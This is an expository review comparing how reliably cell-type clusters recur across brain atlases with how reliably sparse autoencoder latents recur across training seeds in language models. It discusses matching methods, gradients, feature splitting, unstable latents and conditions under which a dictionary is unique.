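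Marker genes also become scarcer at finer levels. Fischer and Gillis (2021), in *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?*, looked for genes at least four times as active in one group as in its neighbours at the same level of the motor cortex taxonomy. The median number fell from 397 for a class to 108 for a subclass and 35 for a cluster. Only about half the clusters had a marker that was active in most of their cells and in few others. A quarter had one that met this standard with every sequencing technology.

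But some fine clusters were very distinct. "Sst Chodl", the long-range interneurons that also ranked first in the 2018 comparison, had up to 43 such markers in a single dataset. Across clusters, the number of markers had a correlation of 0.4 with the MetaNeighbor score. A cluster's level in the hierarchy therefore only roughly predicts whether it will recur.

### Predicting genes that the clustering did not use

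A replicability score that declines gradually doesn't show where to stop dividing categories. To estimate a limit, the motor cortex team used cross-validation, which tests a description on data not used to make it.

They divided the genes at random into two sets and clustered all the cells using only the first set. They then split the cells into a training group and a test group. They calculated the average activity of each second-set gene in each cluster's training cells and used these averages to predict the same genes' activity in the test cells. They repeated the procedure at many resolutions and recorded the mean squared error each time.

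The error is high with too few clusters, because each average combines cells that really differ, and also with too many, because each average comes from few training cells and is noisy. The error therefore falls and then rises as the number of clusters increases, and the number at which it is lowest is an estimate of how many clusters are reliable.

In practice the bottom of the U was broad, and a simplified calculation for one gene suggests why. Suppose a cluster has n training cells and the gene varies among them with variance σ². Predicting a new cell from the cluster's average gives an expected squared error of

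σ² (1 + 1/n)

Splitting the cluster into two random halves doubles the second term, to 2/n. With 100 cells, this pointless split raises the error by only about 1%. Now suppose that the cluster really contains two equally common groups whose averages differ by δ, and let σ be the standard deviation within each group. Separating them lowers the error if

δ > 2σ / √n (approximately)

To justify a split, two groups of cells must differ by at least 0.2 standard deviations when there are 100 training cells, but by only 0.02 when there are 10,000. So cross-validation hardly penalises a few unnecessary clusters, and a larger sample can justify splitting cells over smaller differences.

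With enough cells, all but one of the datasets supported about 100 clusters or more, and the datasets with the most cells supported up to about 600. In a separate test with a fixed resolution setting, the number of neuronal clusters rose with the logarithm of the number of cells, although few new clusters appeared beyond about 80,000 cells.

The team then made the test harder by taking the labels from a joint clustering of eight RNA and epigenetic datasets. They clustered the data using half of the genes and checked how well the clusters predicted the other half in each dataset. On the SMART-Seq data from whole cells, this test supported at most about 100 clusters.

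The team concluded that the data support a range of about 30 to 116 types rather than a single number. They judged this range from several tests, because cross-validation within the largest datasets supported many more clusters. They thought the structure behind those 600 clusters was real, but that at least some of it was continuous variation within types.

### Two atlases with 5,000 clusters each

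Whole-brain atlases go far beyond this range, though they cover many more regions. The Allen Institute's atlas, by Yao and colleagues, has 5,322 clusters. They tested it by holding out a fifth of the cells at a time and assigning them to clusters using marker genes. The median accuracy was 0.87 for clusters and 0.98 for subclasses. These figures measure how well cells fit categories that were defined using those same cells, so another laboratory's data could easily agree less.

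*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) describes the Broad Institute's atlas, which appeared at the same time as the Allen atlas. The Broad atlas is based on sequenced nuclei instead of whole cells and has 5,030 clusters, close to the Allen total. French and colleagues compared the two atlases and found 2,009 pairs of clusters that were reciprocal best matches, or 38% of the Allen clusters and 40% of the Broad ones. Stricter thresholds left 612 high-confidence pairs, about 12% of the clusters in each atlas.

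The figure of 2,009 reciprocal pairs needs a nonzero baseline, because random scores would also produce reciprocal pairs. French and colleagues used scores that are the same in both directions, so each pair of clusters has one score. A pair is reciprocal if its score is the highest of the 10,351 scores involving either of its clusters. If the scores were random, the probability of this would be 1 in 10,351, so about 2,600 of the 5,322 × 5,030 pairs would be reciprocal even if the lists had nothing in common. Real scores are not independent, because similar clusters have similar scores, so 2,600 isn't a proper chance level for the atlases. But it does mean that the number of reciprocal pairs is not, by itself, evidence of agreement.

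Cell location is much better evidence, because French and colleagues did not use it to match the clusters. In 81% of the reciprocal pairs, the same brain region, out of 19, held the largest share of each cluster's cells. In a spatial map of the brain, the centres of the paired clusters were 0.43 mm apart on average, compared with 0.95 mm for the next-best candidates. Many of the matches therefore seem to be real, even though cells of the best and second-best candidates are often hard to tell apart by gene expression.

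The matched clusters contain 50% of the cells in the Allen atlas and 76% of the nuclei in the Broad atlas. Both percentages are much higher than the share of clusters that matched, partly because cluster sizes are so uneven. The ten largest Broad clusters contain more than half of the atlas's nuclei, while the smallest contains only 15 nuclei.

Cells in the cerebellum were especially likely to belong to matched clusters, while cells in the hypothalamus were unlikely to. Across brain slices, the share of cells in matched clusters fell as the number of clusters in the slice rose (r = −0.56). The share correlated more strongly with the difference between the numbers of clusters the two atlases detected in the slice (r = −0.71). French and colleagues suggest that diversity makes matching harder, but diversity can't be the whole explanation. Langlieb and colleagues found very high diversity in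 the midbrain and hindbrain as well as the hypothalamus, yet several classes of midbrain and hindbrain neurons had more reciprocal matches than expected.

Agreement at the finest level looks even less settled in other data. A companion study that grouped brain cells by DNA methylation linked 88% of the Allen clusters to at least one of its own groups, but only 145 of the links were one to one. French and colleagues also checked which Allen clusters appeared in all three of the companion studies that had mapped their data to the atlas, and found 32, fewer than the 49 expected by chance. One of the three studies covered only neurons that project to the spinal cord, and the other two shared slightly more clusters than expected.

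Agreement is clearly higher at broader levels, but French and colleagues matched clusters, so they give no comparable rate for classes or subclasses. The high scores against all other cells do suggest that the atlases nearly always agree on roughly what sort of cell a cluster contains, but they don't agree on how many broad categories there are. The Allen Institute's *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain integrated taxonomy*, a joint clustering of the data from both atlases, adds a third set of totals:

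| | Allen Institute | Broad Institute | Joint clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Mostly whole cells | Nuclei | Both |
| Broadest level | 34 classes | 16 classes | 43 classes |
| Middle level | 338 subclasses | 223 metaclusters | 414 subclasses |
| Finest level | 5,322 clusters | 5,030 clusters | 6,721 clusters |

Combining the atlases gave about 7.7 million cells and nuclei to divide, and produced 26% more clusters than the Allen atlas alone. The cross-validation calculation would predict an increase with the larger dataset.

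### Larger dictionaries have less in common

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with different numbers of latents on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same training text and number of active latents. The larger the dictionary, the smaller the fraction of features that two seeds shared. The lower overlap between Llama's larger dictionaries fits this trend, but it comes from a different language model and different text. In the GPT-2 comparison of training texts, larger dictionaries also had a lower match rate between seeds.

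The average cosine between matched latents also fell, so the 0.7 threshold doesn't explain the decline. If anything, a larger dictionary makes a good match slightly easier to find by chance, because it contains more candidates. By contrast, the test for cell clusters gets harder as the clusters become finer, because the competing clusters are more similar.

Some of the decline may come from undertraining. All the dictionaries in this sweep were trained on the same 8 billion tokens, so the average latent in a larger one fired on fewer examples, and latents that fire rarely tend to recur less often across seeds. Longer training increased the overlap, but Paulo and Belrose varied training length and dictionary size separately. Training larger dictionaries for proportionally longer might restore some of the agreement.

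They also considered feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words starting with L might not fire on "lion" because a latent for "lion" fires instead. Absorption becomes more common as dictionaries grow, which would fit the decline in overlap. But it also becomes more common with longer training, and longer training raised the overlap, so absorption is probably not the main cause.

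A concept that has one latent in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it had split into three latents, which fired on letters, on digits and on encoded ordinary text. Similarly, one laboratory's "Pvalb" cluster becomes several in another's list. If splitting were the only change, larger dictionaries would cover the same concepts in more detail, and researchers could in principle arrange the dictionaries in a tree.

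### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested this idea as part of a broader argument about whether SAEs can find canonical units, meaning a set of units that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). Seed dependence already counts against uniqueness. Their experiments test completeness and atomicity, mainly using eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents.

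In the first experiment, called stitching, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They compared each latent in the larger SAE with its nearest neighbour in the smaller one. If the two were similar enough, they called the larger SAE's latent a reconstruction latent, and otherwise they called it novel. They then added the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time and measured the reconstruction error.

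The reconstruction latents needed different treatment, because adding them would represent the same information twice. Leask and colleagues linked each pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose similarity exceeded the threshold. They treated each connected group as a family and replaced the smaller SAE's members with the larger SAE's members. Both steps lowered the error on average. By repeating them, they converted the SAE with 768 latents into one with 1,536, then kept doubling the size up to 12,288.

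The success of the novel latents shows that the smaller SAE was missing information. One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher.

Novel latents were common, at least between the two smallest SAEs. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one, and the other 879 did. By this count, doubling the dictionary mostly added new latents and split relatively few existing ones.

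Stitching can show that a dictionary is incomplete compared with a larger one, but it can't rule out that some very large dictionary would be complete. The reconstruction errors give no sign of a complete dictionary in this range. The first doubling in size reduced the error by 18%, and the last, to 98,304 latents, reduced it by 6%. Unlike the error for cell clusters, this error never started to rise, so it doesn't suggest an upper limit on dictionary size.

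Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained much larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and still considered their list of features incomplete. They observed that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary needed to give it a latent. But the number of latents can overstate the resolution. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary (about 34 million) never fired, compared with 2% in their smallest (about 1 million). The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that fired.

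### Taking latents apart

Some reconstruction latents were each similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, which splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs also combine features. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE could describe every coloured shape with six latents, using two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". With nine latents, it could have one for each combination and use only one at a time. This adds no information, but the sparsity penalty favours it.

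Latents that represent combinations of features could also explain some of the loss of agreement. Ten colours and ten shapes, for example, need 20 basic latents and allow 100 combinations. If two SAEs have 40 latents each, and each uses its other 20 for combinations chosen at random, they will have four combinations in common on average. They would then share 24 of 40 latents, or 60%, whereas two dictionaries with only the basic latents would share all 20. Agreement would recover in this toy case once the dictionaries were large enough to hold every combination. SAEs trained from different seeds probably share more of the common combinations than this example suggests, and fewer of the rare ones.

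To test whether latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE from about four meta-latents, drawn from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

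Leask and colleagues then checked whether such breakdowns made sense. They gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, written descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

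These results support the claim that many latents are not atomic, but less strongly than the Einstein example suggests. The four wrong answers were random latents, so the language model rarely had to tell Einstein from another physicist. Comparing a cell cluster with all other cells has the same weakness. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder vectors, and the other 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The network might also use the Einstein direction as a single unit, even though it lies close to the directions of related concepts.

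Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They tested only two language models and no SAEs as large as Templeton and colleagues' largest. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and picking the one that suits the task.

### Falling back to a broader category

A taxonomy helps when fine clusters fail to match, because each cluster belongs to exactly one group at the next level up. A researcher who can't find a particular *Pvalb* cluster in another laboratory's list can still check whether the cells are *Pvalb* interneurons. In the test by Yao and colleagues, accuracy was higher for subclasses than for clusters, which suggests that most of the misplaced cells landed in another cluster of the right subclass.

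Falling back to a broader category helps only if datasets agree on the broader categories, which isn't guaranteed. Werner and colleagues reassigned mouse interneuron clusters that recurred across mouse datasets but had been put in the wrong subclasses. Using the subclasses instead of those clusters would have replaced reliable units with misleading ones. Merging clusters may not help either. French and colleagues tried it on the whole-brain atlases and gained only slightly more reciprocal pairs. But merging also reduces the number of clusters that can form pairs, so that count is a poor measure of whether the merged groups agree better.

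An ordinary SAE dictionary has no hierarchy. If one seed produces a latent for country names in Supreme Court citations and another doesn't, nothing in the dictionary links it to a broader latent, such as one for legal citations, that a researcher could look for instead. A smaller SAE trained on the same activations might supply broader latents, and Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that these would be more likely to recur. The families that Leask and colleagues used for stitching show how to link latents across the two sizes, but they do not form a tree. Many latents in the larger SAE had no counterpart in the smaller one, and others had several, as "blue square" would belong under both "blue" and "square".

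Matryoshka SAEs divide one dictionary into nested groups of latents, and training requires each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest group provides a coarse level, but the nesting doesn't specify which of its latents is the parent of a given latent outside it. This group could serve as a fallback only if it recurred across seeds more reliably than the full dictionary. Researchers could test this by training the same Matryoshka SAE from several seeds and matching latents separately at each group size.

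## When the same region is divided differently

Falling back to a broader category helps only when the fine units of one analysis fit inside the coarse units of the other, and often they don't. Two analyses can cover the same cells or activations and describe them equally well, but divide them at different boundaries. Matching unit by unit then gives a low score, even though nothing is missing from either analysis.

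### A gradient and a plane

Suppose cells lie evenly along a gradient of gene expression. One laboratory cuts the gradient into halves and another cuts it into thirds. The lower third fits inside the lower half and the upper third inside the upper half, but the middle third is split evenly between the two halves. Its Jaccard index with either half is 0.25, and the two clusterings have an ARI of 0.44, even though both laboratories measured the gradient perfectly. Merging clusters doesn't help, because no combination of thirds makes a half.

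Dictionaries can disagree in a similar way. Suppose that activations fill a plane, and that one SAE has learned directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another has learned directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each set divides the plane into three wedges, and every point in a wedge is a sum of non-negative multiples of the two directions at its edges. Both SAEs can therefore express every point exactly with at most two active latents. For the point (1, 0), the first SAE needs only its latent at 0 degrees. The second adds its latents at 60 and 300 degrees:

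(1/2, √3/2) + (1/2, −√3/2) = (1, 0)

The closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, so the best cosine is 0.5 and no feature passes the threshold of 0.7. If the points are equally common in all directions, the training loss gives no reason to prefer either dictionary, because each is just the other one rotated. A comparison of the planes that the dictionaries span would find perfect agreement. (So would the PW-MCC that Song and colleagues use, but for a bad reason. It ignores signs, and every direction in one dictionary has its exact opposite in the other.)

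### Gradients within cell types

Many brain cells lie along gradients. In *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics*, Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues (2018) sorted 3,663 inhibitory neurons from one region of the mouse hippocampus into 49 clusters. On a map that placed similar cells close together, the clusters formed ten well-separated "continents", but clusters on the same continent often blended into each other. The clustering algorithm gives each cluster a single average expression profile, so it divides a gradient into several clusters. The number of clusters rose roughly in proportion to the number of cells. This rise could come from dividing gradients more finely or from finding real but rare types.

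Maps of this kind can be misleading, so Harris and colleagues also tested pairs of clusters directly. For each cell, they calculated how much better its whole expression profile fitted one cluster than the other. The scores for basket cells and axo-axonic cells, which contact different parts of excitatory neurons, formed two separate humps. Those for ivy cells and a group of neurogliaform cells formed a single hump. The statistic d′, which is roughly the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, was 7.2 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second. Two groups of *Cck* interneurons fell in between, at 3.1, which suggests that how discrete two types are is a matter of degree.

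The gradients also carry biological information. Harris and colleagues fitted a second model that left out the clusters and assigned each cell one continuous number. This number was highest in cells that contact the bodies of excitatory neurons, and lowest in cells that contact the far ends of their dendrites or other inhibitory neurons. Many genes rose or fell with it in the same way on different continents. Some of the variation may reflect recent activity rather than fixed identity. In one class of neurons from the visual cortex, genes that changed when mice moved from darkness into light were weakly correlated with the same gradient (r = 0.26). If so, two laboratories could find different numbers of cells at each point along a gradient just because their animals had different experiences.

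All of this comes from gene expression, and other properties might still divide the cells cleanly. Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, checked this with Patch-seq. In this method, an experimenter records a neuron's electrical activity through a fine glass pipette, fills the cell with a dye that reveals its shape, and draws out its RNA for sequencing. They sequenced 1,329 neurons and assigned those that passed quality control to 77 of the 90 neuronal types in the motor cortex taxonomy.

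Broad families, such as the *Pvalb* and *Sst* interneurons, mostly differed in electrical behaviour and shape, but types within a family usually did not form separate groups. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, larger differences in gene expression went with larger electrical differences (r = 0.60). In one family of excitatory neurons, gene expression changed smoothly with depth in the cortex instead of jumping at the boundaries between layers. Some types were exceptions, such as the chandelier cells, which looked uniform. Scala and colleagues liken the taxonomy to a banana tree, whose leaves are big but few, and contrast it with the olive, whose leaves are small and numerous. This would explain why the motor cortex atlas supported a range of 30 to 116 types instead of a single number.

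Scala and colleagues could not rule out that technical problems with Patch-seq, or a cell's exact position, caused some of the variation within types. *Inter- and intra-animal variation in the integrative properties of stellate cells* notes that researchers usually pool cells from many animals, which could make a few discrete types look like a continuum if each type's properties differed slightly from one animal to the next. Pooling is a concern for the Patch-seq data because the neurons came from 266 mice, about five per mouse.

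Pooling can't explain a continuum within a single animal, though. Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (*An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, 2025) studied the shapes of 32,571 excitatory neurons from the visual cortex of one mouse. A neural network summarised each neuron's dendrites as 32 numbers, and the team repeatedly clustered these from random starting points. For comparison, they did the same with artificial data containing 20 groups. When the groups were far apart, the runs agreed with an ARI of at least 0.85, and agreement fell as the groups were made to overlap. With 20 clusters, runs on the real neurons agreed with an ARI of 0.63, almost the same as for artificial groups with heavy overlap (0.62), and no other number of clusters stood out as more stable.

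Disagreement between seeds can therefore be a sign of a continuum, but it can't prove there is one, because the artificial data with the matching score did contain 20 groups. Weis and colleagues accept this and treat the difference between clusters and continua as one of degree. They also found some clearly separate cells, notably a group of large neurons in layer 5.

The same contrast appears within a single human brain region. Ravichandran, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiomolecular mapping reveals anatomical organization of heterogeneous cell types*, used tissue from ten donors to divide the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, into spatial domains. Three neighbouring domains appeared in all the donors, but their boundaries moved when the algorithm started from a different random state. The team concluded that these domains were better described as continuous gradients.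 Small islands of a specialised cell type, by contrast, had sharp edges.

A gradient can itself replicate. According to *Conserved and specialized features of thalamocortical wiring revealed by single-cell projection mapping*, neuron types in the sensory thalamus of the mouse and marmoset are ordered along a continuous change in gene expression, and the same order recurs in the parts of the thalamus that serve different senses. Two laboratories could easily agree on this order but disagree about where one type ends and the next begins.

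### When two laboratories make the same cut

Two laboratories can still agree on how to divide a gradient. Suppose both cut the even gradient at its midpoint, and two cells' similarity falls steadily with the distance between them. Without noise, every cell in the second laboratory's lower half is more similar, on average, to the first laboratory's lower half than any cell in the upper half is. MetaNeighbor would give the match an AUROC of 1, even though the cells on either side of the cut are nearly identical. The stricter one-versus-best score would also be 1, since the upper half is the only other candidate.

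The laboratories could have drawn the same boundary without copying each other. The k-means algorithm with k = 2 splits an even gradient at its midpoint wherever its centres start, so the method alone can produce a perfectly replicable boundary. Shared marker genes or default settings could also produce one.

The pairs that Harris and colleagues tested give a sense of scale. If two groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

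AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 1.5, the value for the ivy and neurogliaform cells that merged into one hump, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. MetaNeighbor uses a different measure of similarity and would not give exactly this score, but 0.86 is comfortably above the 0.7 that the Gillis lab considers strong. Two equally large groups of this shape show no dip between them until d′ exceeds 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

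Even a large d′ does not prove that there is a gap between two clusters. The two halves of an even gradient have averages about 3.5 standard deviations apart, because cutting the gradient also makes each group narrow. To detect a gap, a researcher has to look at the cells near the boundary, as Harris and colleagues do with histograms. *A transcriptomic atlas of mouse cerebellar cortex comprehensively defines cell types* describes another method, which orders the cells from one cluster to the other and fits an S-shaped curve to each gene's activity. A steep curve suggests a boundary, and a shallow one a gradient.

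### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that dictionaries trained from different seeds divide a shared region differently. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Every SAE received the same billion activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

With this many runs, they could estimate a reappearance probability for each latent. They took one SAE as the anchor and checked, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

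p̂_i = (number of other SAEs with a match for latent i) / 95

They called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05, which means an unstable latent had a match in no more than four of the other runs. In the main comparison of SAE types, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. An appendix gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting, so these shares are approximate. The average probability was about 0.75, but many latents recurred almost always and a smaller, separate group almost never did.

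The unstable latents fired somewhat less often than the stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also responded to different things. Typical unstable latents fired on words that begin with "Tro" or "Whit", while typical stable ones fired on reflexive pronouns or on phrases such as "no longer". When a language model wrote explanations of the latents, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. These counts cover only latents with reasonably accurate explanations. From the explanations alone, GPT-5 correctly classified 88% of latents as stable or unstable in a test with 50 of each.

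To test how much the latents mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues masked randomly chosen ones by setting them to zero. They masked four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for unstable latents firing less often and less strongly. They then measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Masking unstable latents barely lowered it, while masking a quarter as many stable latents lowered it substantially. The same was true of GPT-2's ability to predict the next token when the masked reconstruction replaced the real activation.

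Seed dependence therefore mostly affects latents that matter little for reconstruction. This is less reassuring for someone who wants an inventory of everything the model represents, because a latent that rarely fires adds little to average performance even if its concept is important on the few tokens where it appears.

GPT-2's layer 7 is also a fairly typical case. With dictionaries of the same size, 22% of latents were unstable in GPT-2's layer 4 and 3% in layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, the share was between 0.5% and 4%. Quadrupling the dictionary size lowered the share from 22% to 9% in GPT-2's layer 4 but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries, but that trend evidently depends on the model, the layer and the matching method.

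Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the main experiment with between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens. With more training, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable latents kept rising slowly. Undertraining may therefore explain why some latents recur only sometimes, but it does not seem to explain why others almost never recur.

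### Stability and reconstruction

The type of SAE mattered more than the length of training. The table gives results for the same GPT-2 layer and dictionary size. The HierarchicalTopK variant trains one dictionary to reconstruct well with several different numbers of active latents.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
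| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed worse. With about 60 active latents, they left 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. A less sparse ReLU SAE, with 91 active latents, reconstructed about as well as a TopK SAE with 32 and was still far more stable. JumpReLU offered a better tradeoff, matching the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents and only slightly more active ones.

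These results agree with Paulo and Belrose, who found ReLU more stable than TopK on GPT-2, but not with Song and colleagues, who found the opposite on Pythia. BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch, gave almost the same results as TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the hard limit causes much of the instability.

They also tried changing the loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little. Ordinary squared error gives these directions little weight, and unstable latents may lie in them. The change made the dictionaries more stable but made reconstruction much worse.

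### The subspaces of unstable latents

In the plane example, individual directions failed to recur but the plane did. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real dictionaries. They first estimated how many dimensions the unstable decoder vectors occupy, using the effective rank:

ER = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Here p_k is the k-th singular value of the matrix of decoder vectors, divided by the sum of all the singular values. A singular value measures how much the vectors extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. ER, the effective rank, is n if the vectors extend equally along n directions, and smaller if they extend mostly along a few of them. For sets of equal size, the effective rank of the unstable vectors was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones.

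Next, they took the subspace spanned by the r most important directions of one SAE's unstable latents and measured how much of another SAE's unstable vectors lay in it. This subspace captured those vectors almost as well as the second SAE's own best subspace did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one SAE also worked nearly as well on another. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 0.7, whereas labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2.

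So each run puts its unstable latents in much the same part of the activation space, and their directions are not arbitrary. But that part is large, since an effective rank of 59% to 65% means roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture, on average, 59% of the squared length of arbitrary vectors. The overlap between seeds is therefore most informative for small values of r.

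Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability by making artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly every time. The latents for the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25 and often matched no true feature. However, the subspace they occupied was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

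The experiment shows that crowding features into a low-dimensional region is enough to make them unstable, but not that crowding causes the instability in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown this for every unstable latent. They also note that the sizes of the stable and unstable groups depend on their thresholds for cosine and probability, although the main trends held under reasonable changes to both.

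### Days, colours and years

Concepts that vary continuously would create regions of this kind. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied activations from Llama 3.1 8B for text about days of the week, colours, temperatures, ages and years. The activations for each concept formed a smooth curve or surface, with similar values close together. Days of the week, for example, formed a ring. When the team moved an activation gradually from the centre for Wednesday to the centre for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape seems to affect what the model does.

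An SAE can use only straight directions to describe a curved surface. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the surface, and their activations act as coordinates. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the surface, much as clusters cover a gradient of gene expression. On artificial data, SAEs captured the surfaces when an intermediate number of latents were active. When more were active, many redundant latents with overlapping stretches fired at once, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

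The real SAEs, of five types, were mostly in this diluted state. They needed many more latents than the surface had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others fired on the years of a particular decade.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains seed dependence, since different starting weights could produce different, equally valid tilings of the same surface. The argument is plausible, but their main experiments do not compare tilings across seeds. It also does not fit well with the GPT-2 results, where unstable latents mostly responded to spelling rather than concepts such as dates or colours. Fragments of words may form continuous surfaces too, but neither study tests this.

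If tiling is the cause, researchers should match groups of latents between runs instead of individual latents. Finding these groups is hard. For days, colours and temperature, latents describing the same concept did not have especially similar decoder vectors. Measures of which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, separated the three concepts much better.

### When sparse data fix the dictionary

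The plane example had no correct answer because the points were equally common in every direction. Suppose instead that all the points lie on three rays, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Only a dictionary with those three directions can express every point with a single latent. Sparse data can therefore determine a unique dictionary, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which this happens.

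One condition concerns the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, use the standard result that if the spark is greater than 2k, no activation can have two different codes with k or fewer active features. The reason is short. If codes z and z′ gave the same activation, then

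W_dec (z − z′) = 0

and z − z′ would have at most 2k non-zero entries. A set of 2k or fewer dictionary vectors would then be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

In a space of 768 dimensions, vectors in general position have a spark of 769, so 64 active features are no problem. But any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so a single plane containing three or more features lowers the spark of the whole dictionary to at most 3, however many dimensions the space has. This is why the 20 crowded features in the artificial data were vulnerable while the other 80 were not.

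Each point can have a unique code under a given dictionary even when the dictionary itself is not unique. In the plane example, each of the two dictionaries gives every point only one non-negative code with two or fewer active latents. Zhou and Klindt cite earlier work that extends uniqueness to sparse coding, where the dictionary is also unknown. In that case, the dictionary is identifiable if the data also include enough examples of enough different combinations of features.

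Real activations could violate these conditions in several ways. Two features that always fire together in the same proportion are indistinguishable from one feature. A concept that lies on a curved surface has no fixed direction. The SAE may also have the wrong number of latents. If it has too few, it has to leave features out, and different seeds may leave out different ones. Spare latents can duplicate or combine features arbitrarily.

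The uniqueness results also assume an ideal procedure that finds the sparsest code, but an SAE's encoder makes a single pass and may activate the wrong latents even when the dictionary is right. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their theorem about capture. For a surface in a k-dimensional subspace, the theorem requires that k latents span the subspace and that no two latents in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more in absolute value. For a plane the limit is 1/3. The directions in the plane example exceed it because they are 120 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 1/2 in absolute value. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the SAE captures the subspace, so two seeds may still produce different directions within it.

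### Local optima as a rival explanation

Runs with different seeds can also disagree when the data have one best clustering and no gradient. For example, three well-separated groups of cells might lie on a line, centred on 0, 10 and 14. A k-means run with k = 3 may start with two centres in the first group and one between the other two. The cells in the first group stay closest to the first two centres and all the others stay closest to the third, so the algorithm stops at a local optimum, with the first group split and the other two merged. Another seed may find the three real groups.

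Ghosh and colleagues' theorem has two separate conditions, uniqueness and successful training, and either can fail. Paulo and Belrose attribute differences between dictionaries to local optima, while Gerasimov and colleagues emphasise the choice between different directions in a shared subspace.

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Instability remains after 10 billion tokens, which is evidence against simple undertraining but not against runs getting stuck in local optima, since more training would not free them. Unstable latents might occupy the same subspace in every run because many dictionaries are equally good there, or because training most often gets stuck there. ReLU SAEs are more stable, but this also fits both explanations, since a penalty on total activation could either break ties between dictionaries or make the best one easier to reach.

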